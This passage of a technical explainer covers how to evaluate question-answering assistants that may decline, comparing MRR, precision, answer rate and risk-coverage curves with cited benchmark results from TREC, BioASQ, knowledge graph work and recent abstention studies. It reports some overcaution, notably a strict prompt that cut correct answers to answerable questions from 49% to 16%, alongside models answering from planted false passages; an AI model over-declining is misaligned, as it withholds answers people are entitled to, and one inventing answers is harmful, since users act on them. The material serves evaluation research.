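B leads clearly, whereas A leads on the MRR of displayed answers. If only 100 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the same proportion as at TREC, and each system behaves as before on each kind of question, A scores 0.587 and B scores 0.582. B overtakes A when about 11% of the questions are unanswerable. An evaluator with TREC's mix of questions would have found that the old and new scores both ranked A first, and would have missed how differently the two systems treat questions with no answer.

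The new score has another drawback for single answers, because it gives half a point for a false answer to an unanswerable question but nothing for declining an answerable one. An assistant that shows one answer would therefore score higher for inventing a parental leave policy for Lisbon than for failing to find the one for Porto. The scoring makes some sense for lists, where one false item wastes less of the reader's time than five.

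### Accepting and rejecting facts in knowledge graphs

Research on knowledge graphs allows a more direct comparison, because several models have scores for both ranking and deciding. The previous section described an experiment by Speranskaya and colleagues in which two models tied on MRR but differed greatly at accepting or rejecting facts. The full experiment covered four kinds of model, each in two sizes that used 64 or 128 numbers to represent an entity. The table lists them from highest to lowest MRR.

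| Model and size | MRR | F1, one threshold | F1, a threshold for each relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE, 128 | 0.321 | 0.134 | 0.204 |
| ComplEx, 128 | 0.293 | 0.021 | 0.190 |
| ComplEx, 64 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.181 |
| TransE, 128 | 0.293 | 0.108 | 0.159 |
| TransE, 64 | 0.283 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| DistMult, 64 | 0.266 | 0.159 | 0.184 |
| ConvE, 64 | 0.263 | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| DistMult, 128 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.163 |

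With one threshold for all queries, the order changed a great deal. The smaller DistMult, sixth on MRR, came first, and the smaller ConvE, seventh on MRR, came second. In 17 of the 25 pairs of models with different MRRs, the model with the higher MRR had the lower F1. Choosing by MRR would have been worse than choosing at random, though eight related models are a small sample.

MRR and F1 agreed more closely when each relation had its own threshold. The larger ConvE ranked first on both, and the model with the higher MRR had the lower F1 in only 10 of the 25 pairs.

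A single threshold worked badly for the larger ComplEx, but a test without unanswerable queries would not have revealed this. On queries whose correct answers were all still in the graph, 38.4% of the facts it accepted were correct, the second-best precision of the eight models. When Speranskaya and colleagues added the nonsensical queries, its precision fell to 0.9% because the nonsensical facts it accepted far outnumbered the correct ones. The larger ConvE's precision fell only from 23.2% to 15.5%.

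These F1 scores are an imperfect guide to assistants because the models could accept several facts per query, and the test counted true facts as false if they were missing from the data. Both problems affect the absolute scores more obviously than the comparison between models.

A change that improves a model's decisions can also improve its ranking. Speranskaya and colleagues modified the smaller TransE so that it learned the shape of the region in which each relation's true facts should fall. Its MRR rose from 0.283 to 0.330, higher than that of any model in the table. Its F1 rose proportionally more, from 0.111 to 0.146 with one threshold and from 0.161 to 0.220 with separate thresholds. With one threshold, however, its F1 was still lower than that of the smaller DistMult, whose MRR was only 0.266.

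Researchers had been testing whether models could tell true facts from false ones well before this. In 2018 Wang and colleagues described the method, called *triple classification*, as one of two in wide use, although ranking was more common. *CoDEx* (2020), which introduced benchmarks drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia, suggests that triple classification fell out of favour because early tests made the problem seem almost solved. Those tests replaced one entity in a true fact at random, and models easily rejected the false facts this produced.

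*CoDEx* added plausible false facts. Five models classified true and randomly generated false facts with at least 97% accuracy, but their accuracy was about 80% to 84% when the false facts were plausible. On the medium-sized dataset, TransE was the best of the five with random false facts (98.6%) and the worst with plausible ones (79.7%).

The models' order by MRR also differed from their order by classification score, but by less than in the experiment by Speranskaya and colleagues. On the small dataset, RESCAL was fourth of five on MRR, at 0.404, and first at classifying the plausible facts, at 84.3%. ComplEx was first on MRR, at 0.465, and fourth at classification, at 83.6%. But less than one percentage point separated the top four models at classification, so chance could account for much of the change in order. On the medium-sized dataset, ConvE was third on MRR and first at classification,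 and the other four stayed in the same order. TransE was last by both measures on both datasets.

*CoDEx* used a separate threshold for each relation, which may explain why the two orders were so similar. In both experiments, MRR was a passable guide to decisions when each relation had its own threshold. It failed badly only when one threshold applied to every query, as it usually does in an assistant.

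A more recent proposal, *Start from Zero* (2024), drops the queries. The model predicts a set of new facts, and the evaluation scores the whole set using measures including precision and recall. The paper warns that a model can inflate its precision by predicting very few facts. It also proposes a ranking score that rises with each additional true fact and falls with each additional false one. MRR, by contrast, does not fall when more false items appear below the first correct one.

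### What evaluations report in 2026

At least one large question-answering evaluation, BioASQ, still uses MRR as its official measure. BioASQ is an annual challenge in biomedical language processing, and 45 teams entered its main question-answering task in 2026. Some of its questions are "factoids", which have a short answer such as the name of a gene or drug. Under BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines*, teams submit up to five names for each factoid, ordered by confidence.

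The results have three columns for factoid questions, defined in BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications*: strict accuracy (hits@1), lenient accuracy (hits@5) and MRR. MRR decides the official ranking, and *From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) confirms that it still did in 2026.

The MRR column is based on the assumption that every question has an answer. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts supplied answers for all 280 test questions, 71 of which were factoids. In one phase, systems receive relevant passages selected by the experts, and according to the guidelines, these contain enough information to find the answer. In an earlier phase, called A+, systems have to do their own searching, which may fail even though an answer exists.

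Under these rules, as at TREC-8, a system has nothing to gain by declining. BioASQ also asks for a paragraph-length answer to each question, and if a team submits a message such as "no answer", it gets zero on all four criteria that human markers use. That is reasonable when every question has an answer, but the results cannot show how a system would treat a question without one.

A second BioASQ task, Synergy, does include questions that may not have conclusive answers yet. Experts ask about developing topics, and systems search for evidence over four rounds. But Nentidis and colleagues explain that the systems answer a question only after the experts decide there is enough evidence and mark it "ready to answer". The experts therefore make the decision that an answer-or-decline assistant has to make for itself.

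In the first batch of phase A+ of BioASQ's 2026 *Task 14b*, MedQA-4 had the highest MRR, with 0.4783 in all three factoid columns. It therefore put the right name first on 11 of the 23 factoids and did not list it at all for the other 12. For those 12 questions, it may have given wrong names, no names, or some of each. The score is the same in every case, though the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor using the system.

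The columns can also disagree about which system is better. Two systems from the second batch, which had 20 factoids, are an example:

| System | Right name first | Right name among the five | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-2 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.385 |
| UR-IW-1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.350 |

MedQA-2 has the higher MRR because it listed the right name below first place on four questions. If each system showed only its top name, UR-IW-1 would give one more right answer. A difference of one question out of 20 is too small to show which system is better, and all the batches are about this size. Still, the official ranking would place MedQA-2 higher even if users saw only one name.

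MRR and first-place accuracy can also disagree when a team is choosing which method to use. Roh and colleagues compared models and prompts on questions from the previous year's challenge. GPT-5.2, given all the passages, put the right name first on 46% of the factoids and had an MRR of 0.532. GPT-4o, with a step for checking its own answers, put the right name first on 50% and had an MRR of 0.500. A team aiming for the official ranking would prefer the first set-up for its higher MRR, although the second put the right name first more often. The choice between these two did not matter here because another set-up beat both on both measures.

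In their final system, six language models proposed names, and the system kept only those suggested by at least three models, ranked by number of votes. MRR does not require this cutoff, since extra names at the bottom of a list can never lower the score. The number of votes is a promising confidence score for deciding when to decline. A developer could show an answer only if at least four or five models suggested it. The team came first on the factoids in one of the four batches, but that result does not show whether the votes would separate right answers from wrong ones.

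Knowledge graph papers follow the same practice. *Efficient and Scalable Neural-Symbolic Search for Complex Query Answering* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to answer queries that combine several facts, such as finding people who graduated from the same institution as their spouse. Its main result for simpler queries is that the method retains 97% of the MRR while running ten times faster and searching a tenth of the space. For a paper about speed, comparing MRR is a sensible way to check that the candidates are still in a good order.

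The paper also mentions question answering as an application and cites language models' tendency to make things up as a reason to use knowledge graphs. MRR alone is not enough to support that use. A fuller test is possible because the method already gives each candidate a truth value between 0 and 1. Researchers could add queries that have no answer, accept the top candidate only if its value passes a threshold, and count how many false answers are accepted.

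## Building a test set that includes questions with no answer

To count false answers, an evaluator needs questions that the assistant should decline. These are harder to collect than answerable questions, because a system can often recognise artificial ones without consulting its sources, and some that look unanswerable turn out to have an answer. The table compares four ways to collect them.

| Origin | What the questions test | Shortcut for the system |
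|---|---|---|
| Logs of users' questions | How the system handles what people really ask | Declining anything vague or garbled |
| Questions written from documents | Whether it notices that a plausible question goes beyond its sources | Spotting invented or unfamiliar names |
| Answerable questions with the answer removed | Whether it notices a gap in material it could otherwise use | Declining when the remaining passages are off topic |
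| Questions with false premises | Whether it challenges a mistaken assumption | Denying the existence of anything it cannot find |

### Questions from users and from documents

*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examines two collections of questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and TyDi QA has questions by native speakers of 11 languages. Annotators looked for each answer in one Wikipedia article. They found none for 50% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA.

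Asai and Choi then rechecked 450 of the unanswerable Google searches. They judged 38% to be ill-defined, including one that was just the name of a band and its album. Another 51% were reasonable questions that no single paragraph of the article answered. Only 3% had a false premise, such as that a Harry Potter film came out in 2008. For the remaining 8%, the annotators had missed an answer that was in the article.

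Logged questions are realistic, but their wording often reveals whether they have an answer. Google searches for "top 10" lists, for example, were usually unanswerable because no single paragraph contained the whole list. A classifier given only the question, without the article, correctly predicted whether a Google search was answerable 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common label and 83% for a full question-answering system that had the article. An evaluator can check a new test set for this problem by training a classifier on the questions alone.

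Writers can make unanswerable questions harder to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, the dataset introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to look like answerable ones about the same paragraphs. A strong system's F1 score was 86% on the previous version of the dataset and 66% on SQuAD 2.0. Asai and Choi's question-only classifier was right on only 63% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, where guessing would get 50%.

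But by then a system that also read the paragraph was right on 94%. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 finding by Yatskar that these questions are generally easy to detect because many rely on jumbled names, false premises or a change of topic. Comparing a question with one short paragraph is also much easier than searching a whole handbook.

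A newer method is to write questions from documents that postdate the system's sources. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) did this with a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Systems could search the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test had 700 questions that those pages answered and 300 based on pages that editors created later. One of the 300 is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a search finds passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

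Thakur and colleagues rejected questions with giveaway words such as "new", "recently" or the name of a month. They also trained a classifier to tell questions with an answer from questions without one by their wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 when they hid the words that appear in page titles and 0.80 when they left them in. Some of this difference in wording is unavoidable, because the unfamiliar items are the reason the questions have no answer.

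The study tested 27 language models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 40 set-ups in all. On average, the models replied that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without search and 56.4% with one round of search. When the models could request up to two more rounds, the figure fell to 46.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 68.5% to 69.3%, so a test with only those questions would have shown a small improvement from the extra searching.

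### Removing the answer

With this method, an evaluator can ask the same question with and without the answer available. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small language models five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, one passage contained a plausible falsehood, such as the wrong singer's name in place of the right one.

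When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With the false passage present, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Telling the models to reason about the passages first reduced the rate only to 37.8%. Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one based on the passages. This cut the rate to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions for which they had good passages, down from 79.3%.

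These models would have scored almost perfectly at declining on a test that only removed passages. But the misleading condition may be too harsh. A model without another source cannot detect that a fluent passage is false, and Setiawan counted even a correct answer as a failure. The result also may not hold for larger models, since the largest of the three had only 8 billion parameters.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from ten-option multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if none of the choices was correct and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point. The table shows results for six of the nine models they tested.

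| Model | Correct choices, all options present | Wrong choices, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% |

GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than Qwen3-8B on the original questions, but made a wrong choice nearly three times as often when no option was right. Not knowing the answers explains only a little of this. On questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered correctly in all three runs, it made a wrong choice 27.6% of the time after the correct option was removed. This rate rose to 41.1% when the instructions explained the scoring but did not mention that all the options might be wrong.

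However, Kim and Jung did not let the models abstain on the original questions. A model that abstained whenever it could would have scored perfectly on the altered questions, and the results would not have shown how many good answers it was withholding. A test set should mix both kinds of question and let the system decline any of them.

### False premises and other unsuitable requests

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduced UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates six categories of unanswerable request for any document collection. For most categories, a language model writes a request based on a random passage and explains why it fits the category, and a second prompt checks the result. For the last category, the tool writes questions from recent news and checks that the collection doesn't contain the answers. Three of the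 researchers reviewed samples of the requests and found that 92% fitted their categories.

The table shows how often two models of the time responded acceptably to requests based on one of the collections.

| Category | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Whether "a pet" is allowed, without saying where | 17% | 30% |
| False premise | When the first Disney resort in Georgia opened (there is none) | 81% | 94% |
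| Nonsensical | How to turn purple into time | 46% | 79% |
| Unsupported format | A request for a photo from a text-only system | 32% | 88% |
| Safety concern | How to disable the seat-belt alarm in other people's cars | 58% | 76% |
| Not in the collection | A question based on recent news | 81% | 95% |

The two models were almost equally accurate on answerable questions, at 84.8% and 85.2%, but their overall scores on the unanswerable requests differed by 24.5 percentage points. Scores varied even more between categories of unanswerable request. GPT-4o would score 81% on a test containing only requests with false premises and 17% on one containing only underspecified questions.

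The prompt also made a large difference. On the same collection, changing the prompt raised the share of acceptable responses from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing accuracy on answerable questions. On a harder collection, the strictest prompt raised that share from 61.7% to 88.0%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.0% to 16.0%.

If most of the unanswerable questions have false premises, a system can do well by answering that anything it can't find doesn't exist. One model in the Minecraft test replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, although it was already in the game. A test set therefore also needs questions about real things that the sources do not cover.

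### Showing that no answer exists

Nobody can read a million documents to confirm that an answer is missing. For TREC's 2002 evaluation, NIST's assessors searched about 1,033,000 news articles for answers to questions from search-engine logs, and the organisers kept some questions for which the assessors found none. A question counted as unanswerable only if no participating system had found a right answer either (Voorhees, *Evaluating the Evaluation*, 2003). Of the 500 questions, 46 met this standard.

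An evaluator comparing systems A and B could do the same on a smaller scale by searching the handbook in several ways, collecting both systems' answers (including their best guesses on questions they declined), and having someone check every candidate against the text.

Automated checks can help, but they usually cover only the passages a search returns. Thakur and colleagues had a language model check each question against retrieved passages, then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They removed 21 malformed questions but found none that the old pages answered. However, the standard search in their tests left the source passage out of its first five results for 9% of the answerable questions. If an evaluator labels questions using the assistant's own search, such failures will make answerable questions look unanswerable, and the assistant will get credit for declining them.

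The evaluator also has to decide whether a language model's memory counts as a source. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used UAEval4RAG to generate questions outside two document collections. Systems built on three leading models gave the expected answer to 26% to 39% of them, apparently from memory. The share fell to 12% to 19% on the researchers' own questions, which combined facts from several recent articles. For a handbook assistant, an answer from memory is unsupported even if it is true, because staff need to know what the handbook says.

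#### When assessors disagree

In 2002, three assessors independently marked each TREC response as right, inexact, unsupported or wrong. "Inexact" meant that the response included too much or too little, and "unsupported" meant that the cited document did not back it up. The assessors disagreed on 1,886 of 15,948 responses, or 11.8%. But most responses were obviously wrong. Among the responses that at least one assessor did not mark wrong, the assessors disagreed on about half.

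A third of the disagreements were only about whether a response was right or inexact, such as whether "Kidman" was enough when the full answer was "Nicole Kidman". But in 466 cases, one assessor marked a response right and another marked it wrong. Such a disagreement can also change whether a question is labeled answerable, since one right response was enough for that label.

The order of the systems was fairly stable across assessors. When Voorhees ranked them by the number of right answers, using one assessor's judgements at a time, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.945 with the official ranking. Disagreement between assessors matters more when a decision depends on an absolute figure, for example if a company will release an assistant only if fewer than 5% of its answers are wrong.

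Agreement between annotators does not guarantee a correct label either. Annotators had unanimously called unanswerable all of the 8% of Google searches whose answers they missed. Suppose the same share of the 300 unanswerable questions in the test of A and B, or 24 questions, had an answer. At their usual rates, A would have answered about 19 of them and B about 3. If those answers were all right, A's precision among answers would rise from 45.6% to 47.7%, and B's from 76.0% to 76.6%. Such labelling errors penalise the system that answers more often, but here their effect is far too small to change which system has the higher precision.

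Flawed test questions can matter more when error rates are low. Kim and Jung excluded 119 of their 1,237 mathematics questions. In 72 of these, another option might have been correct, as when both 1:4 and 15:60 were listed for the same ratio. The other 47 had errors in the original labels. If the excluded questions had been kept, Gemini 3.0 Flash would have appeared to choose wrongly 16.0% of the time instead of 9.9%.

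### Sorting the replies

Once the questions have labels, the evaluator has to sort each reply as right, wrong or declined. Language models often give replies that don't fit neatly, so it helps to set rules in advance. These would suit an answer-or-decline assistant:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with a hedge, such as "probably 28 days" | Right or wrong, ignoring the hedge | Wrong |
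| An admission that it doesn't know, followed by a guess | Right or wrong, according to the guess | Wrong |
| A partly correct answer | Partly right, recorded separately | Wrong |
| A claim that the thing in question does not exist | Wrong | Right to decline only if the sources support the claim |
| A refusal for safety reasons | Declined, recorded separately | Declined, recorded separately |

The hedge makes no difference here because a user may act on the number anyway. Other evaluators may reasonably choose differently. Peng and colleagues accept a balanced reply that covers several interpretations if the question is underspecified, and Thakur and colleagues give half a point for a partly correct answer. With any rule, an evaluator can check whether the choice affects the comparison by counting partial answers first as right and then as wrong.

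Safety refusals need their own count because they are weak evidence of whether a system can recognise missing information. Peng and colleagues point out that an apparent safety refusal can also result from missing information. For example, a Disney chatbot might decline to explain how to commit a financial crime simply because its documents don't cover the subject. Replies that the evaluator can't read or that break off also need a separate count. Kim and Jung left these out of their percentages, and for Qwen3-8B they made up about 23% of the replies to the altered questions.

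The rule for what counts as declining to answer can change which system looks better. Thakur and colleagues used a strict rule that did not count a reply as declining if it denied that a real item existed. Under this rule, with one round of search, the model Command A declined 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models declined 35.1%. Under a lenient rule that counted such denials, the rates were 72.0% and 73.9%. Without search, turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the average rate of declining by 14 points under the strict rule but raised it by 1.9 points under the lenient one.

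#### Errors by an automated judge

Evaluators often have a language model sort the replies. The model Thakur and colleagues used matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled replies. Peng and colleagues used three language models to judge whether replies were acceptable, and the models' labels matched the researchers' own on 81% to 84% of 150 replies.

Suppose a judge sorts any reply correctly with probability a, whether it is an answer or a decline. If a system really declines a share p of the unanswerable questions, the judge will on average report a share

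q = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

A declines 20.0% of the unanswerable questions and B declines 86.7%, a gap of 66.7 points. A judge that is right 96% of the time would report 22.4% and 83.7%. One that is right 84% of the time would report 29.6% and 74.9%, which shrinks the gap to 45.3 points. An evaluator who has measured a on a hand-labelled sample can undo the effect:

p = (q − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

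This correction assumes that the judge's error rate is the same for both systems and both kinds of reply, but judges may have trouble with a particular style. When Thakur and colleagues tried two other judges, most of the disagreements concerned replies that first admitted ignorance and then denied that the item existed. A system that often replied this way would score higher with some judges than with others, so the hand-labelled sample should include replies from every system being compared.

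### Adjusting for the mix of questions

Precision among answers depends heavily on how many of the questions are unanswerable. If users will ask a different mix from the one in the test, the evaluator can adjust the result. Let u be the expected share of unanswerable questions. For each system, the test gives three rates:

- c, the share of answerable questions it answers correctly
- w, the share of answerable questions it answers wrongly
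- f, the share of unanswerable questions it answers

The expected precision among answers is then

(1 − u) × c / ((1 − u) × (c + w) + u × f).

For A, c is 410/700, w is 250/700 and f is 240/300. For B, they are 380/700, 80/700 and 40/300. If 10% of users' questions are unanswerable, A's expected precision is 0.9 × 0.586 / (0.9 × 0.943 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 56.8%.

| Unanswerable questions | A's precision | B's precision | A's wrong answers per 1,000 questions | B's wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
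|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.8% | 80.8% | 401 | 116 |
| 30% | 45.6% | 76.0% | 490 | 120 |
| 60% | 27.3% | 63.3% | 623 | 126 |

As the share of unanswerable questions grows, B gives about the same number of wrong answers, because it answers wrongly about as often on answerable questions (11%) as on unanswerable ones (13%). Its precision falls mainly because there are fewer questions it can get right. A also has fewer questions it can get right, and it gives many more wrong answers.

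The share of unanswerable questions differs widely between test sets. It was about 9% in TREC 2002 and 60% in TyDi QA. To estimate the share for a particular assistant, an evaluator can take a random sample of its users' questions and label each one as answerable or unanswerable. If the true share is 30%, a sample of 200 questions would give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of it 95% of the time.

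The formula assumes that c, w and f stay the same when the mix changes. They may not if users ask different kinds of unanswerable question from those in the test, or if their questions change after release. The effect could be large, since among the six categories, GPT-4o gave unacceptable replies to 19% of questions outside the collection and 83% of underspecified ones.

If the evaluator knows roughly how common each type will be, they can replace u × f with a sum that has one product for each type, u₁ × f₁ + u₂ × f₂ + …. They can do the same for easy and hard answerable questions. But each type then needs enough questions of its own, because a rate of 80% measured on only 50 questions has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

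## Precision, answer rate and the curve that joins them

System B's precision of 76.0% and system A's 45.6% were measured at different thresholds. B answers half of the 1,000 handbook questions and A answers nine in ten. A stricter threshold would raise A's precision and a looser one would lower B's, so a fair comparison requires measuring both at the same answer rate.

*Precision among answers* is the share of given answers that are correct. The *answer rate*, also called coverage, is the share of all questions the system answers, rightly or wrongly:

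precision among answers = right answers / answers given

answer rate = answers given / all questions

A developer can easily raise precision or answer rate by letting the other fall. If the threshold is so high that the system answers only its surest question, and that answer is right, precision is 100%, while removing the threshold makes the answer rate 100%. Multiplying the two doesn't help, because the product is hits@1 on the displayed answers (41% for A and 38% for B), where a wrong answer scores the same as a decline.

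TREC's LiveQA track sent questions newly posted on Yahoo Answers to competing systems, which had a minute to reply and could decline. Human assessors graded each answer from poor to excellent. The main ranking used the average grade over all questions and counted a decline as a poor answer (Agichtein, Carmel and colleagues, 2016, *Overview of the TREC 2016 LiveQA Track*). The track also published precision over the answered questions only.

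One run from the University of Maryland answered 642 of the 1,015 questions. It came seventh by average grade but second by precision, with 63.2% of its answers graded fair or better. When only "good" and "excellent" answers counted, its precision was the highest of all 26 runs.

Answering less often doesn't guarantee better answers. Two other runs each answered about a quarter of the questions (262 and 260), with precision of 45.4% and 28.1%. The average for all runs was 42.2%, so the second run was less precise than average despite answering so few questions.

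The choice of denominator hardly matters for a system that answers almost everything. In NIST's *Live QA Track results*, a Carnegie Mellon run left 23 of 1,087 questions unanswered, and its answers were rated fair or better for 54.3% of the questions it answered and 53.2% of all questions. The gap was much wider in the 2017 medical edition, for which *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) reports median results of 33.1% over answered questions and 24.5% over all questions.

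### Watson's two targets

IBM's Watson is the best-known system whose developers aimed for both high precision and a high answer rate. They built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants press a buzzer if they want to answer and lose money if they are wrong. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a winning system would have to answer about 70% of the questions with more than 80% precision, within about three seconds per question.

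They explained the measures with two hypothetical systems, both of which get 40% of the questions right if they answer everything. One has perfect confidence, meaning it is surer of every right answer than of any wrong one. If it answers only the 50 it is surest about out of 100 questions, those include all 40 right answers, so its precision is 80%. The other system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision is 40% at any answer rate. Hits@1 would be 40% for both.

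Ferrucci and colleagues also analysed nearly 2,000 past games. The winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the questions with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered 62% on average, with 92% precision. These answer rates understate what the contestants knew, since they could answer only when they buzzed in first.

IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, had been one of the best at TREC. On 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, its precision was 47% on the 5% it was most confident about and 13% when it answered everything. The 47% is based on only 25 clues, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points, but PIQUANT was clearly far from the target at both answer rates.

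Which of two simpler systems was better depended on how often they answered, so one point on the curve is not enough to compare them. One searched text for the words of the clue, and the other looked up the clue's names in a database. The text search got more right when both answered everything, but its precision hardly improved when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. The database system was more reliable when it found a match, but its precision fell quickly as it answered more.

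By the end of 2008, Watson could answer 70% of the questions with about 70% precision. Two years later, its precision at the same answer rate was about 85%. During the games, Watson's answer rate varied. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports that its threshold for answering rose when it was ahead and fell when it was behind.

### From Chow's rule to selective prediction

Engineers faced the same trade-off in the 1950s with machines that read printed characters. A machine could pass a smudged letter to a clerk instead of guessing. Chi-Keung Chow worked out when it should do so: it should reject a character if the probability of the most likely reading is below a threshold. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out this rule and the relation between errors and rejections.

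To see why no other rule does better, suppose a system will answer m questions, and pᵢ is the true probability that its top answer to question i is right.

1. The expected number of right answers is the sum of pᵢ over the m questions it answers.
2. If it answers a question with p = 0.6 and declines one with p = 0.8, swapping them adds 0.2 to that sum.
3. Swaps stop helping only when the system answers the m questions with the highest p, which is what a threshold on p achieves.

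The expected error rate among answers is then the average of 1 − pᵢ over the answered questions. Someone who knew the true probabilities could therefore calculate the whole trade-off between error rate and answer rate without an answer key.

Real systems can only estimate probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of item, much as Speranskaya and colleagues tuned one for each relation in a knowledge graph. Evaluators should therefore measure the trade-off on labelled questions rather than calculate it from the system's own confidence.

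El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name *selective classification* for classification with an option to reject, and called the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. Researchers use the broader term *selective prediction* when the output is something other than a class, such as the answer to a question. *Selective risk* is the error rate among answers. Its general form, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it, allows errors of different sizes:

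selective risk = (sum of the losses on answered questions) / (number of answered questions)

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the average loss over the answered questions is 1 minus precision. An evaluator who gives half credit for partly correct answers can use a loss of 0.5 for those.

There are two common ways to turn the trade-off into a goal. The first, used in the next section, is to assign penalties to errors and rejections. The second, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes, is to set a maximum selective risk and find the highest coverage that stays within it.

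### Drawing the curve by hand

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate among answers at each answer rate. To draw one, an evaluator turns off the confidence threshold so that the system answers every question, then records each answer's confidence and whether it is correct.

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same ten questions. Sorted from most to least confident, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, their results are:

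- A: 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1
- B: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

A is right six times and B is right five times. The evaluator then lowers the threshold one answer at a time and recalculates the error rate at each step.

| Answers given | Answer rate | A: wrong so far | A: error rate | B: wrong so far | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0% |
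| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 40.0% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 60% | 2 | 33.3% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 3 | 42.9% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 80% | 3 | 37.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 44.4% | 4 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40.0% | 5 | 50.0% |

If a company will accept an error rate of at most 20%, A can answer only one question in ten, while B can answer six. A's extra right answer doesn't help because A's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

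The *area under the curve* reduces each curve to one number, and lower is better. With ten answers, it is the average of the ten error rates, which is 0.346 for A and 0.197 for B.

### The same area at TREC in 2002

TREC used this measure in 2002 under another name. Each system had to give exactly one response to each of the 500 questions and list the questions from most to least confident. The *confidence-weighted score* for Q questions was

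(1/Q) × Σ (number right among the first i) / i, for i = 1 to Q.

Each term in the sum is the precision of the i surest responses, or 1 minus their error rate. The average of the terms is therefore 1 minus the average error rate:

confidence-weighted score = 1 − area under the risk-coverage curve.

For the ten questions above, the scores would be 0.654 for A and 0.803 for B.

Voorhees reported that a run called "exactanswer", with 271 right answers, scored higher than "pris2002", with 290, because exactanswer was better at putting its right answers first. The order can affect the score far more than 19 right answers do. With 271 right out of 500, a system scores about 0.54 if it lists its responses in random order and about 0.87 if it lists every right one before any wrong one.

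The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Voorhees compared runs on separate halves of the questions and estimated that a 500-question test would rank two runs wrongly less than 5% of the time only if their scores differed by at least 0.07. By that standard, pris2002 scored too close to the two runs below it in her table to be reliably ranked above them, but exactanswer, which was above it, scored at least 0.07 higher.

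The score was somewhat less stable than a simple count of right answers when a different assessor marked the responses. Voorhees attributed this to the score's sensitivity at the top of the list. Changing the mark on a system's most confident response would move the score by about 0.014, compared with 0.000004 for its least confident response.

Sakai objected that the score measured only whether a system was more confident about one question than another. The same objection applies to any risk-coverage curve, because the curve would be identical if a system halved all its confidence values. An evaluator who needs the values themselves to be meaningful has to check them separately.

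### A and B at equal answer rates

To extend a curve beyond a system's own threshold, the evaluator needs *forced answers*, which are the system's best guesses on questions it declined to answer. The evaluator uses them only for measurement.

In the final round of Watson's televised quiz match, every contestant had to respond. The clue was for an American city whose airports are named for a hero and a battle of the Second World War, and Watson answered "Toronto". According to Gianchandani, its confidence was 14%, below its normal threshold for answering. Chicago, the right answer, was second at 11%, so Watson's ranking would have scored a reciprocal rank of 0.5 even though its answer was wrong.

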